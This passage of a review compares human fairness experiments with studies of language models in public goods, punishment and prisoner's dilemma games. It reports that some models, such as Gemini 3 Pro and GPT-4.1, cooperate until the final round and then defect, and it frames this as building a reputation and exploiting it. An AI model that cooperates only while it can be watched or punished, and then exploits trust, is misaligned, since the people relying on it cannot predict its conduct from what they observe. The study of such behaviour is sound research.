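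Punishment wiped out the gain from withholding tokens. In fixed groups, students received about 0.42 more punishment points for each token they contributed below the others' average. Each point removed about 3 tokens at typical contribution levels, so a student who withheld a token gained 0.6 tokens but lost about 1.3 to punishment. In changing groups, the loss was only about 0.65 tokens, barely more than the gain. This may be one reason why only the fixed groups came close to full contribution, though Fehr and Gächter put more weight on a stable group's opportunity to settle on a common standard.

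The students' punishment is harder to explain as strategic, because those in the changing groups had almost no chance of benefiting from a free-rider's later contributions. Fehr and Gächter also ran two sessions in which nobody met the same person twice. The results were similar, and students punished free-riders even in the last round. Another 33 students read about a group member who contributed 2 francs while the others contributed 14 to 18. Their median rating of how angry they would feel toward that person was 6 on a seven-point scale. Fehr and Gaechter (2003), in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, likewise report that cooperation flourishes when people can punish and breaks down when they can't, and they identify negative emotions toward free-riders as the immediate cause of the punishment.

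In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that couldn't. By the last round, they earned about 20% more if their membership had stayed the same and 10% more if it had changed.

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the fixed-group game in several societies and found that people sometimes punish high contributors as well as free-riders, and that how much they do so varies between societies (*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, 2008). Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, suggests that punishment of high contributors can be retaliation by free-riders against the contributors who punished them. Whatever the motive, such punishment raises *P*(20) and so weakens the incentive to contribute. In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, average final-round contributions rise from 3.0 tokens without punishment to 15.2 with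 it.

### Why a collapse need not mean selfishness

Contributions can collapse even in a group with few or no selfish members, so a collapse doesn't show that most people contribute only out of fear of punishment. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the usual decline to imperfect conditional cooperation. Many people are willing to contribute if others do, but want to contribute somewhat less than the others.

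Suppose a group's average contribution starts at 10 tokens, and in each later round every member contributes 80% of the previous round's average. The average falls to 8 tokens in the second round, 6.4 in the third and 1.3 in the tenth. If everyone contributes 90% instead, it still falls to 3.9 by the tenth round. This happens even though nobody in these groups is trying to make as much money as possible, and everyone would keep giving if the others did.

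Inequity aversion gives an even more abrupt result. For groups, Fehr and Schmidt's formula averages the earnings gaps between a player and each of the others. Everyone receives the same amount from the pot, so the gap between two players' earnings equals the gap between their contributions. If the three others each contribute 20 tokens, a player who withholds one token gains 0.6 and ends up one token ahead of each of them. She therefore contributes everything if *b*, her weight on being ahead, is above 0.6.

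Now suppose that one of the three contributes nothing. Withholding a token still puts her further ahead of the two contributors, but it also reduces her disadvantage against the free-rider. She keeps contributing only if

(2/3) × *b* > 0.6 + (1/3) × *a*,

where *a* is her weight on being behind. No player whose weights meet Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions can satisfy this condition. One free-rider is therefore enough to make every fair-minded member of the group stop contributing. If the group can punish, on the other hand, Fehr and Schmidt show that even a minority of fair-minded players can sustain full contribution.

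Misunderstanding could also produce a decline. Burton-Chellew and colleagues have argued that some people contribute because they don't realize that contributing loses them money. These people would give less as they learned this, even if they had never cared about the group. Fehr and Gächter reject confusion as an explanation of their own results because students responded sensibly to punishment. In fixed groups, students who were punished after contributing fewer than 20 tokens raised their next contribution in 89% of cases. I agree with Fehr and Gächter about the sudden changes. Learning can explain a slow decline, but people are unlikely to have learned how the game works in exactly the round when punishment ended.

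The sudden drop shows that the threat of punishment had been supporting contributions, but it doesn't show how many people feared being punished. A conditional cooperator who expects the free-riders to stop giving has a good reason to cut back in the same round. To separate fear of punishment from conditional cooperation, a researcher has to hold the other players' contributions fixed. One way is to ask each person how much she would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. According to Teo, human conditional cooperators say they would give 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token the others give.

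### Adding punishment to a game between Qwen models

Teo ran the public goods game on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The sizes ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. For the game without punishment, Teo tested every combination of model size and four other settings, including temperature and whether the prompt described the players as teammates or rivals. Each of the 360 combinations had 24 groups of four players, to match 96 participants from the Swiss city of St. Gallen.

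The human participants' contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. Teo concludes that the models don't revise their expectations during the game. When Teo told the models what the others would contribute, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from the others, depending on temperature, which is close to the human range. The 7-billion-parameter model gave 0.25 to 0.34 tokens more, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model at most 0.23.

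Contributions can stay flat even when each member's giving depends on what the others give. If each member contributes 5 tokens plus half of the others' average, the group settles at 10. People's contributions decline because they try to give less than the others even when the others give little. A model that gives more than people do when others give nothing can respond just as strongly to the group without its contributions collapsing.

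Teo then added a punishment stage in separate sessions. After seeing the contributions, each model could assign up to 10 punishment points to every other member. Each point took 1 token from the model that assigned it and 3 from the target. The table shows average contributions in the final round. The last column gives the change in punishment for each extra token the target contributed, so a positive number means that higher contributors were punished more.

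| Model size | Without punishment | With punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

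When punishment is allowed, people's final-round contributions rise by about 12 tokens, but these models' contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32. At three sizes, the models clearly punished high contributors more than low ones. If the last column counts points, a player who contributed one more token in a group of 1.5-billion-parameter models lost the usual 0.6 tokens plus almost 1.9 in punishment. A strategic player in that group would have contributed less.

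The largest model mostly punished low contributors, at about the same rate as the students in Fehr and Gächter's changing groups. If the figure is again in points, each extra token contributed reduced a player's punishment by 0.75 tokens, enough to make contributing profitable. The model still contributed no more than it did without punishment.

The prompts may explain this. Teo states that the appendix reproduces every prompt exactly, but none of the contribution prompts mentions a punishment stage. If the models received those same prompts in the punishment sessions, they could have learned that they might be punished only indirectly, for example from lower earnings in earlier rounds. The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment knew about the threat from the start, and their contributions jumped before any punishment took place. I therefore think Teo's results are weak evidence about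 whether a known threat makes Qwen contribute more.

Teo also varied the name of the punishment, calling it "deduction", "fee", "points" or "punishment". The table shows the "deduction" results. Contributions were below the no-punishment level in 15 of the 16 combinations of model size and name that Teo reports. The exception was the 7-billion model with "fee", which gave 16.0 tokens, slightly more than without punishment. The lack of a benefit is therefore fairly consistent, but the size of the drop varies. With the 14-billion model, final contributions ranged from 5.9 tokens under "points" to 10.7 under "punishment".

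The models showed no sign of retaliation between rounds. The correlation between the punishment a model received in one round and the punishment it assigned in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every model size. Teo adds that the models that punished high contributors already did so in the first round, before any model had been punished. This is true of the 1.5-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, but the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors in the first round and high contributors over the whole game.

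When Teo's program couldn't read a model's answer at the punishment stage, it recorded zero punishment. Teo regards the recorded amounts as lower bounds and expects little effect on the relative measures. I am less sure, because false zeros would weaken a correlation and could hide weak retaliation. The paper is also a single-author working draft covering one older model family, so its punishment results need replication with prompts that announce the threat of punishment.

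### A choice between groups with and without sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let models choose whether they could be punished. They adapted an experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had run on people in 2006. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy joined either a sanctioning group, whose members could punish and reward one another, or a group without sanctions, and then chose how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among its members.

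Every copy received another 20 tokens for the second stage. Members of the sanctioning group could spend them on punishments, which cost 1 token and removed 3, or on rewards, which cost 1 and added 1. The prompts included the rules and recent results but no goal for the models to pursue.

The cost of contributing depended on how many copies joined the same group. In a group of all seven, each token returned only 0.23 to its contributor, so giving 20 tokens had a net cost of 15.4, and deterring free-riding took more than five punishment tokens. In a group of two, giving 20 tokens had a net cost of 4. A copy alone in its group profited from contributing because it received the whole enlarged pot, as one copy of OpenAI's o1-preview worked out.

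The last column of the table is an estimate based on average earnings. A reward only moves a token from one player to another, while each punishment token removes four tokens from the game, one from the punisher and three from the target. Average earnings per round should therefore be 40 + 0.6 × (average contribution) − 4 × (punishment tokens per player).

| Player | Average contribution | Chose sanctioning group | Gave 5 tokens or less | Punishment tokens per player and round |
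|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in final rounds | not reported | not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 2.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.5 |
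| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.9 |

The four models without special training in reasoning cooperated more than the five versions of reasoning models, and none of the four ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer. GPT-4o-mini chose the group without sanctions 41% of the time and still contributed a substantial amount there. Avoiding punishment can't explain those contributions, but they could have been a strategy to encourage later contributions, so they don't show intrinsic fairness.

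o1-mini's behavior is the clearest example of strategic play. One copy joined the sanctioning group in the first round and gave 10 tokens, but the others punished it so heavily that it ended the round with about −10.7 tokens. It then moved to the group without sanctions, where it could not be punished, and contributed nothing, as a selfish player would. It explained that there was "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation" and that giving nothing maximized its own payoff. It gave the same explanation in the tenth round.

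Another pattern resembles the even-split default. One copy of o3-mini at medium effort gave 10 of its 20 tokens in all 15 rounds. It first explained this as a balance between private and group benefit, and later said that everyone else was giving 10. The average of 11.1 suggests that many other copies did about the same. Half is an obvious answer to a question about how much to share, so a model that gives half in every round shows little about how it would respond if the threat of punishment changed.

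Llama-3.3-70B matched the human average, but its reasons were partly self-interested. In the sixth round, one copy wrote that giving 20 tokens would maximize the project's earnings and thereby its own payoff, and might influence how others assigned rewards and punishments. It was wrong about its own payoff, because in a group of seven a contributor loses 0.77 of every token given. Some of Llama's cooperation may therefore come from the same misunderstanding that Burton-Chellew and colleagues suspect in people.

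The researchers also had GPT-4o classify the models' written reasons. Among the increasingly cooperative models, 92% of the explanations for contributions cited cooperation and 85% cited maximizing payoffs, which fits Llama's mixture of motives. Only 14% cited avoiding punishment or retaliation, though punishment may still have sustained these models' contributions.

Runs that varied the strength of punishment support the same conclusion. When a punishment token removed only 1 token from the target, Llama contributed 18.8 tokens on average, the same as before. When punishing cost 3 tokens instead of 1, it contributed 18.5. Llama's contributions were already near the maximum of 20, so they had little room to rise, but they could have fallen much further when the threat weakened. o1-mini contributed 6.1 tokens under the weaker punishment and 3.3 under the more expensive one. Each change was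 tested in only one run, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning can undermine cooperation, and Li and Shirado also report more free-riding by reasoning models. But o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens as its reasoning effort increased. The high-effort figure comes from a single run that combines many large contributions with frequent free-riding, so it is too early to claim that reasoning helped. The other comparisons are between different models, which differ in much more than reasoning.

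They also emphasize that models prefer rewards, whereas people assigned 1.66 punishments for every reward. Every model assigned more rewards than punishments, but the preference was weak for o3-mini at high effort, which assigned 0.88 punishments per reward. Llama's ratio was only 0.06 because it gave so many rewards. Its earnings imply that each copy still assigned about one punishment token per round, even in a group where nobody free-rode.

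These results can't show how punishment affects contributions, because the models chose their own groups. Copies already inclined to cooperate may have joined the sanctioning group, while those inclined to free-ride avoided it. To measure the effect of the threat of punishment, researchers would have to assign copies to groups at random. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may choose differently.

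### Punishment among agents told to maximize their score

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, used the four-player payoffs and the rule that each token spent on punishment removes 3 from the punished player. Each group combined Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B and Mixtral-8x22B, and played ten rounds. The prompt described the punishment stage and told each model that its "sole objective" was to maximize its personal score, so sharing can't be a model's unprompted preference unless the model ignored that instruction.

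The models contributed 48% of their tokens, or 9.6 per round, and earned 184 tokens each over the game. If everyone had contributed nothing and never punished, each would have earned 200. With their actual contributions but no punishment, they would have earned about 258 each. Since each punishment token destroys four tokens, the shortfall implies that each player used roughly 18 punishment tokens over the ten rounds.

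When each model could first broadcast one word to the group, contributions rose to 71%, but earnings fell to 127.5 tokens. The same calculation gives about 39 punishment tokens per player, twice as many as before. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that models which signaled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. A higher standard could also have made small shortfalls look worse. In a related session, DeepSeek-V3 considered it worth punishing a player who had given 10 tokens when the others had given 12 to 15.

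Madmoun and Lahlou also raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 4. With four players, each token contributed then returns exactly one to its contributor, so free-riding earns a player nothing extra and punishment isn't needed to deter it. Models that could send one-word messages contributed everything. Under the stated rules, though, ten rounds of full contribution would give each player 800 tokens, so the reported earnings of 480 don't fit unless punishment destroyed the rest.

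All versions of the ten-round game included punishment, so the experiment can't show whether the threat of punishment raised contributions. Llama and DeepSeek contributed much more in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, where the prompt set no goal. The ten-round game's instruction to maximize one's score may explain the difference, but so could the presence of other models and the lack of rewards.

### Removing punishment partway through

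Teo added punishment in separate sessions, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues offered it as a choice, and Madmoun and Lahlou kept it in place throughout. None of them had the same group play first with punishment and then without it, as Fehr and Gächter did with the students.

Separate sessions with and without punishment suit models, because models carry nothing over from one session to the next. Removing punishment partway through a session instead tests whether a record of cooperation, built over several rounds under threat, can sustain high contributions once the threat is gone. If contributions fall in the next round, the record was not enough to sustain them.

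When copies of a model play together, each may cut its contribution only because it expects the others to, as in a group of people. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the model three scripted partners who contribute 20 tokens in every round. For the first five rounds, the partners assign five punishment points to anyone who contributes nothing and none to anyone who contributes everything. Researchers then tell the model in the prompt that punishment is no longer possible and that the partners will keep contributing 20 tokens whatever it does. The second assurance is needed because partners who could stop contributing could still retaliate.

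A model that shares only to avoid punishment should go from contributing 20 to contributing nothing as soon as it reads that punishment has ended. A conditional cooperator has no reason to cut back, because its partners haven't. A model that always gives half would stay at 10. One that copies the published human pattern might reduce its contributions gradually over the remaining rounds, even though its partners had not reduced theirs.

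## Cooperation in the last round, when no one can hit back

In a repeated game, a player can respond to a betrayal by refusing to cooperate in later rounds. If both players know which round is the last, they know that a betrayal in that round can't be answered, though the partner and the payoffs haven't changed. A player who cooperated only to avoid retaliation should then stop cooperating. The last round is therefore a third test of whether fairness is strategic, after removing the veto from the ultimatum game and removing punishment from the public goods game.

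Researchers usually run the test with the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting in the last round therefore earns 2 points more against a partner who cooperates and 1 point more against a partner who defects.

In earlier rounds, the best move depends on how the partner reacts. The table shows what four plans earn over ten rounds against a tit-for-tat partner, who cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

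| Plan | Points against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|
| Cooperate in every round | 30 |
| Cooperate nine times, then defect | 32 |
| Cooperate eight times, then defect twice | 30 |
| Defect in every round | 14 |

A selfish player who knows the partner's rule does best by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth. Backward induction leads to defection from the first round, but only for a player who expects the partner to reason the same way. To choose defection in the last round, the player only has to compare the payoffs and notice that no other round follows.

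People cooperate about 10% to 20% of the time in the final round of such games, according to the human studies that *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* summarizes. As in the public goods game, some of those who stop cooperating may be conditional cooperators who expect their partners to stop.

The test also fails if the players don't know which round is the last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through the fifteenth and final round. The prompts gave the number of the current round but not the total, so the models had no reason to think that they could betray the other player without retaliation. The paper's first version compared their cooperation with the prediction of backward induction, and a later correction withdrew the comparison.

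### Twenty-five models over ten rounds

Felipe Affonso's study, published in April 2026, is the most extensive last-round test of language models. It ran 51,906 trials of 38 games on 25 models from seven developers. The prompts stated the number of rounds and labeled the options with neutral letters. Sixteen of the models, most of them cheaper, played against one another, against copies of themselves and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The other nine, which were more capable, played only against fixed strategies, once for each combination of game and strategy.

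The table shows how often nine of the models cooperated in the ten-round cooperation games. The last column is in percentage points.

| Model | Games | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Change from round 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% | −8.4 |
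| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% | −28.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% | −54.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% | −45.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% | −30.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 616 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 1.0% | −4.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% | −0.8 |

The last column best measures the effect of the threat of retaliation, because little changes between the two rounds except that the partner can no longer respond. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games in round 9 and in none in round 10. Affonso compares this to a theory by Kreps and colleagues in which selfish players build a reputation for cooperating and exploit it at the end. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating until the last round and then defecting has the highest payoff. Affonso presents the pattern as typical of Google's newest models, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1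 did almost the same.

GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round, so it had almost no cooperation to withdraw in the last one. This strategy follows from backward induction, but against a partner who reciprocates, it earns less than half of the possible 32 points.

Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 showed no last-round effect. Their cooperation had fallen well before the end, probably because many of the fixed strategies defect. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. If 60% of its partners cooperated in round 9, this pattern would produce a cooperation rate of about 57% in round 10. The published figure may reflect a model that almost always cooperated in the last round with partners who had just cooperated. According to Affonso, the stronger Anthropic models cooperated 100% of the time, including in the final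 round, with a partner who always cooperated in the standard prisoner's dilemma.

Gemini 3 Pro behaved much like Opus 4.6 until the last round. It cooperated 78% of the time after a partner had cooperated, or roughly 87% excluding the last round, when it never did. A user who watched only the first nine rounds would have had little warning that it would stop cooperating in the tenth.

Comparing these models with people is harder. Affonso compares the 57% with the 10% to 20% for people, but the people in those experiments generally faced other people, who were also likely to defect at the end, whereas some of the models' partners would have cooperated whatever happened.

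The round-by-round rates also pool ten games, and in two of them cooperation can serve a selfish player even in the last round. In one, two players each take up to 50 units from a shared resource, and both get nothing if they take more than 70 in total. If one player takes 35, the other does best by also taking 35, so a selfish player has reason to hold back even when no one can retaliate. In the other, players decide whether to go to a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't crowded, and staying home may be the better choice. The paper doesn't report last-round rates for the prisoner's dilemma alone, which would be easier to interpret.

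The supplement seems to be wrong that each model played between 7 and 20 of these ten-round games. The percentages match the larger counts in the table (56.9% is 41 of 72 games), and the counts for all 25 models add up to the paper's total of 7,668 games. The results for the stronger models are still imprecise, but the difference between 41 of 72 and 0 of 61 is far too large to be chance.

### Changes between generations

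Affonso also compared models from the same company across generations, averaging their cooperation over all rounds. Among OpenAI's small "mini" models, cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 39% with GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% with GPT-5 Mini. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. The paper's headline figure, a 33-fold fall, compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated 1.5% of the time but is smaller than the mini models, so the figure mixes a change of generation with a change of size. Defection less than doubled between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, from 50% to 94%, although the paper warns that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often.

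Google's models moved in the opposite direction, with cooperation rising from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. However, it fell from 56% for Gemini 3 Pro to 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In round 10, the last round, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 1% of the time, and the two Gemini 3 models in the table never did. The newer models' extra cooperation all came in rounds when the partner could still respond, as strategic fairness predicts.

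The overall rate also obscures a change between two Anthropic models. Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 69% of the time overall and Sonnet 4.6 71%, but in the last round, the only one without a threat of retaliation, cooperation nearly doubled from 32% to 59%.

Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes more capable models more cooperative, because its cheaper Haiku models cooperated only about 39% of the time. But Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the previous rounds, and Haiku 4.5's in only 50%. If Haiku 4.5 had responded to its partners' moves at the same rates but met partners as cooperative as Opus 4.6's, it would have cooperated in about half of the rounds after the first. That would remove almost half of the difference between the two models, although partners who reciprocate also cooperate less with a model that defects more.

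The models' written explanations broadly match their choices. The Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation through round 9, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round 10. Affonso reports that the Anthropic models that kept cooperating still mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in the final round. Over all rounds, Opus 4.6 used "fairness" 4.7 times per thousand words, compared with 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano. But Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro used "trust" almost equally often, at 3.9 and 3.8 times per thousand words, even though only Gemini 3 Pro defected at the end.

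The paper's sample explanation from Opus 4.6 is a poor guide to how the model played in the last round. It comes from round 7, when the model cooperated after a betrayal, which it rarely did, and explained that cooperation "benefits us both in the long run". That reason no longer applied in round 10, the last round.

### Does the offer gap predict last-round defection?

A model that shares only under threat should have a large offer gap and defect in the last round. Affonso's paper doesn't report the dictator gifts needed to calculate the gap, so it can't show whether the two go together. It also gives no results by model for its third-party punishment game, in which an observer can pay to reduce the earnings of a dictator who shared too little.

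The ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested in the ultimatum and dictator games allow a rough check. Sonnet 4.5, which appears in both studies, had an offer gap of −2 points, yet its cooperation fell by 29 points in the last round. DeepSeek-R1 gave nothing as dictator and had a gap of 4 points, but Affonso describes its cooperation as flat throughout the ten rounds. The third case is uncertain because the model that Polachek's team calls Opus 4.1 may have been Opus 4.5. If it was, Opus 4.5 had a gap of 16 points, gave only 4% as dictator, and cooperated in 56% of last rounds.

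In these three cases, the offer gap doesn't predict the last-round drop. The two tests may measure different things, since a dictator's recipient has done nothing to earn a share, while a partner in round 10 may have cooperated nine times. A model that returns cooperation but doesn't otherwise share would give little as dictator and still cooperate in the last round. Also, only Polachek's prompt advised players to give as little as possible.

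### Qwen's response to a known end

Teo, whose Qwen 2.5 models did not contribute more when they could punish one another, also tested whether announcing the end of a public goods game changes how much they contribute. One prompt told the models that the game would last ten rounds. The other told them that it had no fixed end and an 80% chance of continuing after each round. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more of its 20 tokens when the end was unknown, depending on the temperature. The smaller models contributed about the same under both prompts.

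The larger model's response makes strategic sense. Suppose the other three players contribute everything until someone free-rides, and nothing after that. A player who free-rides gains 12 tokens in that round and loses 12 in each later round. The game has an 80% chance of continuing after each round, so the player can expect four more rounds and an average loss of 48 tokens. Even a selfish player should therefore keep contributing. The game lasts five rounds on average, half as long as the fixed version, so the higher contributions can't be due to a longer game.

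Teo then added the sentence "This is the final round." to the prompt. The 32-billion-parameter model still gave its usual amount at every temperature but one, and Teo treats the exception as noise. Teo concludes that the model associates open-ended games with more cooperation but doesn't work out what its position in the game implies.

The prompt in the appendix weakens this conclusion. It describes a ten-round game and lists results for only two rounds, but then calls the current round the last. If the experiment used this history, the model had good reason not to treat the round as the last. The model also had to answer with only a number, so it could not work through the contradiction in its response.

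Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, found stronger evidence that models respond to phrasing. They repeated a human prisoner's dilemma experiment on six models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1. Some prompts fixed the number of rounds at one, two or four. Others gave a zero, 50% or 75% chance of another round after each one. A game with a zero chance of another round is the same as the fixed one-round game.

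| Players | One round announced | Zero chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 9% |
| Six models, average | 16% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 | 37.5% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7, with extended thinking | 25% | 62.5% |
| o1 | 0% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% |

People responded similarly to the two descriptions, but Claude 3.5 cooperated every time when the prompt mentioned continuation, even with the chance set at zero. Raising the chance from 50% to 75% increased human cooperation from 27% to 38%, while the models' average stayed at 38%. The mention of a future seems to have affected the models much more than its likelihood did. Claude 3.5's cooperation when the chance was zero can't count as intrinsic fairness, because it mostly disappeared when the same facts were worded differently.

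Affonso's results led Teo to suggest that only models larger than the Qwen models may be capable of backward induction. Capability can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 4.6 defected less in the last round than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, and both Opus models defected far less than GPT-4.1. Older models also don't always ignore the end of the game. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation collapsed in the final rounds of ten-round games played by groups of three agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o or Mistral Large, though the agents may also have been responding to each other's falling cooperation.

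### A settled value or a missed opportunity

Affonso interprets Opus 4.6's last-round cooperation as a terminal value, meaning that the model values cooperation for its own sake. But Affonso acknowledges that the Anthropic models may not have been inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation. A model would cooperate in the last round whether it overlooked a profitable betrayal or rejected it.

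Early models sometimes cooperated in the last round because of errors in reasoning. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), Guo sorted the errors in GPT's stated reasons into three types. The first was the claim that its own defection could cause the other player to defect, although both moved at the same time. The second was treating mutual defection as a risk, although defecting pays more whatever the other player does. The third was expecting retaliation after the game had ended. Cooperation based on this third error is strategic, even though it passes the test for intrinsic fairness.

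However, in another explanation from the same study, a model correctly states that defecting would earn the most and that nobody could retaliate. A model that writes this and still cooperates hasn't overlooked the chance to gain by defecting.

The first of Guo's errors isn't always an error for a language model. Two copies of the same model that receive the same prompt will often make the same choice. If they match with probability *q*, cooperating earns 3*q* on average and defecting earns *q* + 5 × (1 − *q*), so cooperating earns more when *q* is above 5/7 (about 71%). Philosophers disagree about whether a rational player should act on such a correlation when its choice doesn't cause the other player's. A selfish model that acts on it could cooperate with a copy of itself even in the last round. Such reasoning can't explain the results for Opus 4.6, which played only against fixed strategies.

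A simple oversight is also unlikely to explain Opus 4.6's behavior. The prompt gave the number of rounds, and comparing two pairs of numbers is enough to show that defecting gives the higher payoff. The older Sonnet 4.5 lost almost half of its cooperation in round 10, so it evidently detected that the round was different. Sonnet 4.6 could have missed this only if it were worse than Sonnet 4.5 at detecting an obvious feature of the game.

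Habit is a harder explanation to dismiss. By round 10, the prompt contains nine earlier rounds, often with a long run of mutual cooperation, and a language model's basic training is to continue patterns in text. Gemini 3 Pro broke the same pattern every time, so a model can break it, but that doesn't explain why Opus 4.6 didn't. A one-round game avoids this problem because it has no history to continue.

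*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models in one-round prisoner's dilemmas. The models were told either that future opponents would see their choice or that it was anonymous. The current partner could never respond, but others could retaliate after a public choice. The three reasoning models cooperated 12 percentage points more often in public than in private, while the two ordinary instruction-tuned models cooperated only 4 points more often. In private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with the best possible reputation than against those with slightly worse reputations. Jung and colleagues interpret this as exploitation of trustworthy partners, but they call it a small deviation, and it could be noise.

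Even if habit isn't the cause, the data don't establish that Opus 4.6's cooperation is a settled value. The model stopped cooperating with nearly every partner who defected, so its fairness depended on how the partner behaved. Staying loyal to tit-for-tat also lost it only 2 points out of a possible 32. In Affonso's four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the gain from betraying a cooperative partner in the last round ranges from 1 point to 4, but the paper doesn't report last-round cooperation for each version. If the model cooperated less as the gain rose, that would show it prefers to cooperate but will give that up for enough points. That pattern would also be hard to explain as habit or as a failure to notice that betrayal earns more points.

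## Reasoning and internal features as evidence of motive

Claude Opus 4.6 kept cooperating in the last round with partners who had cooperated, but its choices alone can't show whether it valued cooperation or was continuing a pattern. For more evidence, researchers can make a model reason at greater length and see whether it still shares, or they can record and alter its internal activations as it answers.

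### Eight models with and without reasoning

If a model shares because sharing raises its own payoff, more reasoning should lead it to stop wherever sharing doesn't raise it. A model that prefers fair outcomes should keep sharing, because thinking longer about the payoffs gives it no reason to want something else. With more reasoning, habitual sharing is more likely to stop than sharing that comes from a preference for fairness.

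*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models. Three pairs each consisted of a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same company. The fourth was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off and with it on. The title comes from a 2012 study by Rand, Greene and Nowak, who found that people who decided faster in a public goods game contributed more often. Psychologists still dispute what that finding means.

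Three of the games measured cooperation. In the dictator game, the model could give away any part of 100 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either kept 100 points or gave them up so that the partner received 200. In the public goods game, each of four players either kept 100 points or put them in a pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. A player who cooperated lost 100 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 50 in the public goods game, whatever the others did. Each model played each game 100 times, and the table shows the results without and with reasoning.

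| Pair | Dictator gift | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6% → 42.0% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3% → 29.7% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 48.8% → 27.6% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 41.0% → 32.1% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

The dictator column matters most for judging motive because the recipient can't refuse or punish. The reasoning models therefore can't have given less because they judged a threat to be weaker. The prompt does describe future interaction as uncertain, so a recipient might retaliate later. But a model that reasons for longer should be better at noticing that possibility, and the reasoning models still gave less. Fear of retaliation therefore doesn't explain the extra amount given without reasoning.

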